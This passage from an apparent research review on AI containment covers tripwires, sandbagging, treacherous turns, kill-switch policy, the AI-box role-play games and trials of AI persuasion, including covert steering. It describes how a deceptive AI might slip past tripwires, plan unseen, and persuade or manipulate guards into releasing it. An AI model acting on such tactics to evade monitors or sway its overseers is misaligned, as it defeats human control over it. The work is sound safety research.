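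Ability tests have a similar weakness, because a system could get a low score on purpose. Recent models often suspect they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but its good results are harder to interpret.

A sudden change could also happen without deception. At a modest level of ability, a system whose only aim is to increase a company's profits might earn the most by improving the products. At a higher level, it might earn more by manipulating customers. Developers who checked its strategy every month would approve it each time, until it became capable enough to change strategy between two checks.

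For the full scenario to occur, the system would nevertheless have to understand its situation and hide its aims without a slip while still weak enough to control. If it gave itself away in just one session in 1,000, its chance of getting through 10,000 sessions without a slip would be about 1 in 22,000. These odds are the best argument for using tripwires against a potentially deceptive system. However, the resulting alarm would be one of hundreds that reviewers receive, most of them false, and they might patch the problem and restart the system. If the system kept any memory of the event, it would also learn what to avoid.

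Semantic tripwires could be more useful here because they might detect a plan before the system acts on it. For current models, they mostly depend on the system writing its plan down. A system that could plan without writing the plan down, or that could identify who was reading, would be much harder to catch.

### Thresholds and kill switches as policy

AI companies use ability thresholds in their safety policies, but crossing one usually leads to a decision by managers instead of an automatic shutdown. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires additional safeguards before the company releases a model with a "High" level of ability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. A group of safety staff makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The revision also added a provision that lets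 OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly. Crossing the same threshold can therefore lead to weaker requirements because of what a competitor has done.

Governments have been more interested in kill switches, which let people stop a system in an emergency, than in tripwires, which also determine when to stop it. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) take industrial safety as their model, since refineries and chemical plants already have equipment that halts a process in hazardous conditions.

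An AI system could be shut off at many points, from a single chip or a whole data centre to a network address or the software that lets a model take actions. Different organisations control these points, and some may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. A company could deal with a malicious customer by blocking that customer's access, but an agent that had escaped unnoticed might require several broader measures at once. Whoever gives the order would need to know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and how to contact the people who control that measure.

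California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took up the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026, which revived part of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). According to *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (Daily Bruin, 2026), the order gave a state agency until 16 November to develop recommendations, including independent safety audits and faster development of a kill switch, with an outside organisation continually monitoring the switch's effectiveness. The order did not require companies to build one. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), which names four advisers, describes a kill switch requirement only as a proposal under consideration.

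A bill in the US Congress would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, but it was still in committee in mid-September. Hale (2026) reported that month, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

Some of the doubts are technical. Kay (2026) reported in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that the switch might not be feasible. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that stopping a system on known servers is probably trivial, because somebody can unplug a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible.

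Even cutting the power may be harder than it sounds. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity quickly. The authorities might have trouble finding the hardware, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

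The human difficulties are at least as serious. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide before they had all the information. Vermeer added that shutting down a system is costly for the company that runs it, so the company has an incentive not to use the switch even where it is easy to build. Valerie Sizemore of the protest group Stop AI told the Daily Bruin that people rely on AI too much to notice when they need the switch. She campaigns for stricter measures, but her worry resembles the problem of the reviewer who has seen 100 false alarms.

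A shutdown can also stop too much. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Because Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power to issue such orders but no coherent standard for using it. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) raises the same concern about proposed kill switches, since it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified.

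### Triggers that no single person can override

An automatic trigger lets developers make part of the shutdown decision before anyone is under pressure. They agree on a limit before the system has become profitable or said anything to them about a particular alarm. When the alarm comes, the system stops without anybody having to admit a mistake or take the blame for lost revenue. If no single person can cancel the shutdown, bribing, persuading or exhausting one guard is not enough to keep the system running.

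Nitzberg suggests a kill switch in which every chip in a data centre needs a signal from the authorities each minute and stops working if none arrives. If the guards hesitate, disagree or cannot be reached, the system would stop, whereas with an ordinary kill switch it would keep running. The protection would be weak if one official could keep sending the signal, so developers could require signatures from two people at different organisations.

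The main objection is that automatic shutdowns can also do harm. In the earlier example, the tripwire halts nearly 10,000 harmless sessions in every million. These interruptions might be a minor annoyance in a research laboratory, but could be dangerous in a hospital that relied on the system. An attacker could also trigger a shutdown on purpose. People who cannot override a shutdown have a reason to look for ways around the tripwire, or to set its limit so high that it never triggers.

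These objections are weaker for small interventions. Pausing one session disrupts little, so a program could do it automatically on modest evidence, while turning off a data centre might require stronger evidence or a human decision. Any guard could also be allowed to stop the system alone, while a restart would need agreement from several people, including some who did not build it, do not profit from it and have not talked to it. As with two guards on a single box, this helps most if the same argument is unlikely to convince them all. It would also slow restarts, which is a drawback when most alarms are false.

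The same protection would have to cover changes to the limit. Otherwise, a manager who could not cancel an alarm could raise the limit and start the next session. Developers could require the same group's approval and a two-week wait before any increase takes effect, but they would then have to work under a badly chosen limit for at least that long.

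## Role-play experiments in which a person plays the AI

Rules about who may restart a system matter only if guards are likely to give in, and theory is little help in estimating how likely that is. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who expected boxing to fail, tried to find out with a game that became known as the AI-box experiment. One person plays an AI in a box, another plays its gatekeeper, and they talk by text. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI.

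### What the game was meant to test

People who favoured boxing often told Yudkowsky that they would refuse to open the box, and that they could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to change their minds. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal" by making the guard want to release it. Nobody had a superhuman AI to test this with, so he offered to play one himself.

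Because a person plays the AI, a win for the AI player is much more informative than a loss. If a person can talk their way out, a more persuasive AI could presumably persuade the same gatekeeper, but a superintelligence might still succeed where a person fails. The game directly tests the gatekeeper's confidence, since someone who was certain of refusing and then gave in to another human had misjudged themselves.

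### The rules

The first two games had only two agreed rules. The players would talk for at least two hours, and they would keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol after the second game, and says that he had already kept to the AI player's side of it in both. Its main rules are:

- Unless the AI player concedes, the AI cannot lose before the agreed time is up.
- The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking.
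- The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The AI can promise the gatekeeper the moon, but the person playing it cannot promise $100.
- Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts. The AI does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint or a limited internet connection.
- The AI player decides how tests turn out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one, and within the game it works.
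- A single gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI. The gatekeeper can make the AI answer imaginary advice from friends, but cannot consult real ones.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree.

The rule about voluntary release makes the game harder for the AI player than a real escape might be. In one later game, the AI player gained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and got microscopic robots released into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper still won because the AI was officially in its box, though a real guard who had allowed all that would have had little left to protect.

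Yudkowsky wanted to keep the winning argument secret because readers who knew it would tell themselves that it would not have worked on them. Their confidence would prove little, since they might have faced a different argument as gatekeepers. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in.

### Yudkowsky's five games

In March 2002 Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, and Yudkowsky promised him $10 if the AI stayed in the box. Russell released it. David McFadzean played in July for $20. He knew about the first result and still could not imagine being persuaded, but he released the AI too. *AI-box experiment*, a hostile wiki article, points out that neither man had risked any money of his own.

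People then began offering Yudkowsky much larger sums, such as $5,000, if he could persuade them. He played three more games, in 2004 and 2005 according to *AI-Box Experiment*, an amateur history. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when losing. He thought these gatekeepers were mostly curious, and doubted they sincerely believed that no AI could persuade them.

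Gatekeepers released Yudkowsky in both low-stakes games but in only one of the three high-stakes games. Some commentators conclude that his methods stop working once a gatekeeper has something to lose. The gatekeeper who lost the third game partly agrees. He had decided beforehand not to care about the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and he doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to refuse.

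This explanation is plausible, but five games are too few to establish it. If stakes made no difference and the three releases were spread at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would still end in release 30% of the time.

The third game is also weaker evidence than it appears for the claim that people give in even when they have money to lose, because the gatekeeper had chosen not to care about the money he had at stake. He also continued to support boxing afterwards, so whatever led him to release the AI did not convince him that boxes are useless.

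### Games played by others

In July 2002, Justin Corwin reported 26 games in which he played the AI. Many of the gatekeepers, though not all, released him. He set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas in most other games they had volunteered or even paid to play. The results rest on his own report.

Tuxedage, a user of the online forum LessWrong, played the next well-documented games. Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013, then reported two wins that September in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. In one, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper and persuaded the AI to stay in its box, and the AI player conceded. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI and beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic.

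To find out whether this was luck, Tuxedage played the two highest bidders later that month and lost to both. One of them, Alexei, paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if he had released the AI. That game lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage then won two more games, for a record as the AI of three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

Other players have had mixed results. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes a game in which the AI player devised a new strategy but failed to persuade a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, published in early 2024, Datawitch described releasing a housemate called Ra, who played the AI, after about four hours of text chat from separate rooms. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge, believing it was impossible to lose.

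| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's cost of giving in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | A $10 reward | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | A $20 reward | Released |
| By July 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people | Unknown | Many releases, some refusals |
| About 2004–2005 | Yudkowsky | Three people | Large sums of their own | One release, then two refusals |
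| January 2013 | Tuxedage | One person | Unknown | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Unknown | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei and one other | $450 for Alexei | Two refusals |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Two people | Unknown | Two releases |
| 2015 or later | Author of *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* | DaemonicSigil | Unknown | Refused |
| Early 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | Nothing | Released |

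People who won as the AI describe appealing to the gatekeeper's emotions more often than making brilliant arguments. Tuxedage stresses careful preparation and knowledge of the particular gatekeeper, and advises against playing with friends, partly because a friend knows how to tailor an argument. Yudkowsky has revealed only that he used no special trick. Even the gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in January 2013, who had expected a battle of wits, found the game emotionally wrecking and did not want to play again soon.

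### How far to trust the record

Excluding Corwin's games, the AI players in the table won seven of 13. This is a poor estimate of how often gatekeepers give in, because players are more likely to publish a surprising result. One commenter on Datawitch's account reported having "predictably" won as the gatekeeper and suspected that other winning gatekeepers do not bother to report it. Another recalled winning easily in about 2015. Even Tuxedage, who had reason to make winning as the AI sound repeatable, considered such wins rare among the many games people had played.

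Selective reporting could produce most of this effect. Suppose AI players win 10% of games, and players publish 80% of the wins but only 10% of the losses. Out of 100 games, the public would hear about eight wins and nine losses, so the AI would seem to win almost half the time.

The published transcripts have the opposite bias. They include many failed attempts by AI players but hardly any successful ones, because gatekeepers who win are usually happy to show how they refused, while AI players who win want to keep their methods secret.

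Without a transcript, it is hard to rule out explanations that have nothing to do with containment. Outright collusion seems unlikely in Yudkowsky's case, since a player who could arrange his wins would probably not have gone on to lose two expensive games. But a sincere gatekeeper might still release the AI for a reason that no real guard would share, such as wanting people to take AI safety more seriously or being offered something outside the game by a friend.

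An independent reader could settle some of these doubts while the conversation stayed private. A third party read the logs of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic and confirmed that the players followed the rules. One commenter on Datawitch's account proposed that a trusted reader also answer a few narrow questions, such as whether the AI player had used a bribe. The computer scientist Hal Finney suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was.

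The gatekeepers were also an unusual group. Yudkowsky said he would play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. This was a sensible way to test their confidence, but such people may also be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion. The hostile wiki article *AI-box experiment* argues that Yudkowsky won against his own followers and lost to outsiders. A company would presumably choose its guards more carefully, although it might also choose people who are fascinated by AI.

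Even a perfect sample of five games would leave the release rate very uncertain. With three releases in five games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Anecdotes can still refute the claim that people who firmly resolve not to release the AI never do. One honest report of such a person releasing it is enough. Several people have reported giving in after confidently predicting that they would not, and it is unlikely that all of these reports are dishonest or mistaken. A guard's sincere promise to refuse is therefore poor evidence that the guard will refuse.

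### Role-players and real guards

Gatekeepers in a game know that releasing the AI will hurt nobody. *Levels of superpersuasion* objects that Yudkowsky's opponents knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and not guarding a superintelligence. They might have given in out of curiosity, or because they found the story more interesting that way. A guard who believed that a mistake could kill millions of people would probably be more careful.

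However, a game can also make refusal easier. As one participant in *AI box role plays* argues, a role-player who only wants to win can ignore everything that happens in the story, including a cure for cancer. A real guard might have a sick relative and good reason to think the cure would work. Betting money on the game gives the gatekeeper something to lose by releasing the AI, as a real guard would have, but it doesn't reproduce the benefits that a real AI could offer.

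The AI player also has handicaps that a superintelligence would not have. Datawitch mentions the short time limit, the need for a voluntary release and, above all, the fact that Ra is human. Ra knew Datawitch well, but an AI that could read a guard's private messages could also learn a lot about the guard. A real guard might face the system for eight hours a day, rather than for four hours once.

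Small risks add up over repeated conversations, as they do over repeated attempts on a barrier. A guard with a 1% chance of giving in during each daily conversation would have about a 92% chance of giving in at least once over 250 working days, if the conversations were independent. In practice, the daily risk could fall as the guard learns to resist, or rise as the AI learns what works on that guard.

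Some critics doubt the scenario matters, because AI companies now connect their models to the internet without waiting for a model to ask. One commenter on Datawitch's account replied that people at these companies still read what a new model writes before deciding whether to release it. Staff who are sure nobody could talk them into the wrong decision resemble the gatekeepers who were sure they would win.

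### The defence the rules forbid

When an AI is persuasive, its guard's best response is often to end the conversation and consult someone else. Yudkowsky's protocol bans both because he wanted to test a claim about one person's resolve. A containment project has no reason to adopt the same restrictions.

Refusing to engage can be an effective defense, as one game illustrates. A commenter on Tuxedage's post described from memory what were probably Corwin's games. In this account, the only gatekeeper who did not release the AI was a woman who considered AI immoral and would not discuss it beyond a certain point. The 2002 protocol would have required her to keep talking until the time was up.

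A delay might have changed the result of another game. SoundLogic released Tuxedage's AI, but after "a fair bit of thought" no longer stood by the decision. SoundLogic did not consider it a momentary lapse, having been willing to release the AI for some time. If guards had to sleep on a decision, or spend a week away from the system, before acting, this kind of temporary persuasion could wear off first. Under the game's protocol, though, the AI player can announce that the week has passed, so the gatekeeper gets none of the benefit of waiting.

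Prisons use both delay and divided authority. In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, Arenamontanus relayed a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. A prisoner has to convince a system that checks decisions and can punish disloyal guards. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wanted to help would still have to get the prisoner past colleagues at the front door. He proposed giving control of an AI's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it.

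The prison comparison is good evidence that an institution can hold a mind of roughly human ability even though individual guards are fallible. It is weaker evidence that an institution could hold a superintelligence, which might persuade the whole group or escape without anyone's permission. Prisons also don't depend on their inmates for advice, as the owners of an oracle do.

Yudkowsky suggested several variants that would be closer to a real project. A committee might have to agree to release the AI, or several gatekeepers might each be able to open the box but not be allowed to do so alone. The AI could speak to each of them in secret, and they could report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. In another version, the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a harmful gift, and an outside judge would decide whether this had happened. None of the games in the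 table is known to have used these variants.

### AI models in the box

No published study seems to have had a current AI model play the AI against human gatekeepers under rules like these. The closest work tests whether models are willing to argue for harmful positions, and a willing model may still fail to persuade anyone. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, included positions that would undermine human control. In a February 2026 update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, two of three newer models refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracies and undermining control, which earlier models had almost never refused.

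Other experiments do measure success with people, but on easier requests. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) describes tests by Google DeepMind in which a model tried to get people to donate to charity or click suspicious links. Import AI (2026) reported that an AI raised more in real donations than professional canvassers. Somebody who gives part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children has not decided beforehand to refuse and has no duty to refuse.

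Arenamontanus argued that researchers should run the AI-box experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite more than an anecdote, but suspected that the people best placed to do so would rather work on other problems. A good study would recruit gatekeepers with no particular interest in AI, pay them for holding out, and report every game. It could randomly assign them to decide alone or consult a colleague first. If 30% of lone gatekeepers gave in and consultation reduced this to 10%, the study would need about 62 gatekeepers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 250 hours of conversation at two hours per game. The researchers would also need to let participants stop at any time, which the original protocol does not allow.

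## Controlled experiments on how well AI persuades people

Randomised trials avoid two weaknesses of the AI-box games, because researchers count failures as well as successes and assign participants at random. Although the participants do not guard a box, the trials measure how far an AI's arguments persuade ordinary people and what makes those arguments more or less effective.

### AI against expert human persuaders

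Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of an AI chat about a non-political topic.

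The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Background | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | Recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
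| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international contests, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations each in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the individual human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

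The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

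### Holding the AI to human speed and length

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap between the AI and the debaters. The first was to coach 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. These debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI still led by 4.1 percentage points.

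The second was to limit the AI's speed and the length of its replies. It normally replied in under a second and wrote 294 words on average. Under the limits, it took about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, much like a debater. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is good evidence that limiting an AI's output makes it less persuasive, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. It wrote more than 80% less, about 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900, but its effect on opinion fell by only about 30%, to about 9.7 percentage points.

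The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and 12 with them, and across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was. But the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation and were as persuasive as the limited AI. The experiment also restricted speed and length together, so it can't show which restriction mattered more.

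The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A guard might therefore feel well informed after a long conversation despite having been badly misinformed.

Vinge's imprisoned mind could use its speed to spend years planning each message, whereas the AI in these trials benefited from being able to write a lot in 14 minutes. A word limit removes the advantage of writing more, but a fast thinker could still use the extra time to choose its 55 words.

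Guards could impose a much tighter limit than 55 words, such as a one-bit answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They gave 420 psychology students reasoning questions with two possible answers. For each student, they then picked a question that the student had answered correctly and confidently (95% confidence on average). When an AI argued for the wrong answer in a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of students changed their answers. When it named the wrong answer in a single line, without giving reasons, 17% did. The researchers calculated that about 2.5% would have switched by chance.

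Removing the arguments more than halved the AI's influence, but about one student in six still gave up a correct answer because an AI named a different one. Throttling cannot prevent this kind of deference, since a guard can assume the AI is right without hearing an argument.

### False advice and a good track record

A contained AI might give its guards true answers for a long time before it gave them a false one, so it matters whether people can tell the difference and whether they learn from experience. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied this with a ten-question quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. In both cases, the chat partner argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong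 answer to others.

| Correct answers | Quiz taker alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the persuader argued for the right answer | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| When the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70% | 62% | 55% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading people. When Claude recommended a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time, but they would have got many of those questions wrong without any advice, so the fall in accuracy of 15 percentage points is a better measure of the harm.

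Claude's influence also declined during the quiz. Its lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question, almost entirely on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. The decline was sharper among quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer that Claude argued against. After that happened, the rate at which they followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The rate barely changed when the same thing happened with a human persuader, so people seem to have held a mistake against the AI more than against a person.

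Jones and colleagues found less encouraging results about how well people learn. The AI argued for the right answer on either all or none of the four questions before the final one. Half of the students found out the correct answer after each question. The table shows how often the AI then persuaded students in conversation to accept a wrong answer to the final question.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
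|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference, and an AI that had been wrong every time still persuaded almost half of the students. Students who believed its false arguments had no reason to think it had misled them. People in the quiz did become more sceptical, especially those who had already resisted at least one false argument.

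Feedback protected students against an AI that was always wrong, but students were most persuaded by an AI that feedback had shown to be right four times. This resembles the treacherous turn, since guards who have checked an oracle's answers and found them all true may find its first lie more convincing.

True claims also have less of an advantage than one might hope. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects, so its safeguards made little difference.

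Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information was much more effective. It then raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context.

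Among later models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore train a model not to mislead people, but this is of limited use for containment, which is meant to work even if the training has failed.

Participants could not rely on their impression of the AI either. In the first two experiments, they rated it as more informative and less adversarial when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues suggest this is partly because participants already found the theories somewhat credible, so an AI that promoted one seemed to agree with them. A guard who already suspected that a limit was excessive might respond the same way to an AI that argued for removing it.

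### Covert influence

In most of these trials, the AI argued openly for a position. A contained AI might instead influence its guards gradually, through remarks that don't look like persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested gradual, hidden persuasion on 3,160 registered voters, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue, whenever the subject came up naturally, against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

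Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. Average agreement across all three survey questions, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, shifted by about 1 point after the covert argument and 12 points after the open conversation. The open conversation was therefore about as effective as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. The covert effect on the three questions together was statistically significant, but the 1-percentage-point shift in support for the payment could easily be due to chance.

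One reason for the weak result is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in the covert group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But this doesn't fully explain the result. Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of an open conversation. Participants whose usual topics offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief remark in a conversation about something else is a weak form of persuasion. The covert passages on basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

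People who received the covert arguments were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside observers could detect it. This helps containment because guards can keep every message and show it to someone who took no part in the conversation.

The eight-week result may still understate how much an AI could sway its guards. A chatbot that helps someone plan a trip has few natural opportunities to mention basic income, but an AI that wanted internet access could bring it up in almost any technical discussion. An earlier test on the same platform came closer to this situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable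 version shifted opinion about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument did.

Covert influence was stronger still when people asked an AI for help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, and the researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. When people used an ordinary search engine that listed promoted books near the top, 22% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. When they used an AI instructed to steer them towards those books, 61% did. When the AI was also instructed to hide the steering, 41% did, and only 15% noticed any bias.

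Little was at stake in choosing between two novels, so people had no strong reason to resist. Still, guards make many decisions that seem just as minor. A guard who asks which of five software packages to install may have no preference and may not remember the choice a week later, but one of the packages could contain the flaw the AI needs.

### Warnings, corrections and delays

A simple warning can make AI less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, warnings reduced the change in political opinions by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable additional effect.

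Salvi and colleagues had less success when they warned shoppers and labelled the promoted books as sponsored. The share who chose a promoted book fell only from 61% to 56%, which could be due to chance. Warnings may work better in political discussions because people can respond by defending the view they already hold. A shopper without a favourite book has no such preference to defend, and may reasonably think that a sponsored book could still be good.

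A guard already knows that the AI may be trying to manipulate them, since this is one of the reasons for the box. Containment projects may therefore already have much of the benefit of a general warning. They would still have to deal with the remaining influence, which more specific warnings during a conversation may reduce. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI with a hidden aim steered 65.4% of people's decisions, some of them about access to files, and that warnings from a second AI reduced this to 30.4%.

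Corrections can work even after the AI has changed someone's mind. After measuring the effect of the false arguments, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. This correction required somebody to know which claims were false, and it would come too late if the guard had already opened the box.

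Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. They could not detect any remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new decision about donating.

This gives some support for making guards wait before they act on a decision, but it is unclear how long they would need to wait. In Velez and colleagues' test with social media, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, so a one-week delay might do little by itself.

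### Whether personal tailoring helps

Armstrong expected an oracle to look for the argument most likely to work on each guard, and successful players of the AI-box game also stress the importance of knowing the gatekeeper. Experiments provide only mixed support for the idea that tailored arguments are more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages that matched a person's personality or values worked better than generic ones, but also large studies that found little benefit over a strong generic message. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor a conversation with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message.

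In its review of earlier work, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting, and reports that the factual richness of an AI's answers mattered more. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' results for human persuaders. Those who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

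Tailoring a message can also make it less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charity and found that messages tailored to the reader raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An AI that tailored its message to a wrong guess about its guard might therefore be less persuasive than if it had used a generic one.

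*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could work out what it needed to know about its target. A persuader had to get the target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. Which facts it should reveal depended on what the target already knew and valued. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 model did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and values. When it had to ask about them, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well.

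With human targets, o3 was nevertheless more persuasive than human persuaders, most clearly when it could see information about the target. It could change a person's mind without understanding that mind in detail. Keeping personal information about the guards secret, as Turchin recommends, would therefore remove only one source of influence. It may still be worthwhile, because a more capable system could be much better than o3 at asking the right questions and using the answers.

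### From members of the public to guards
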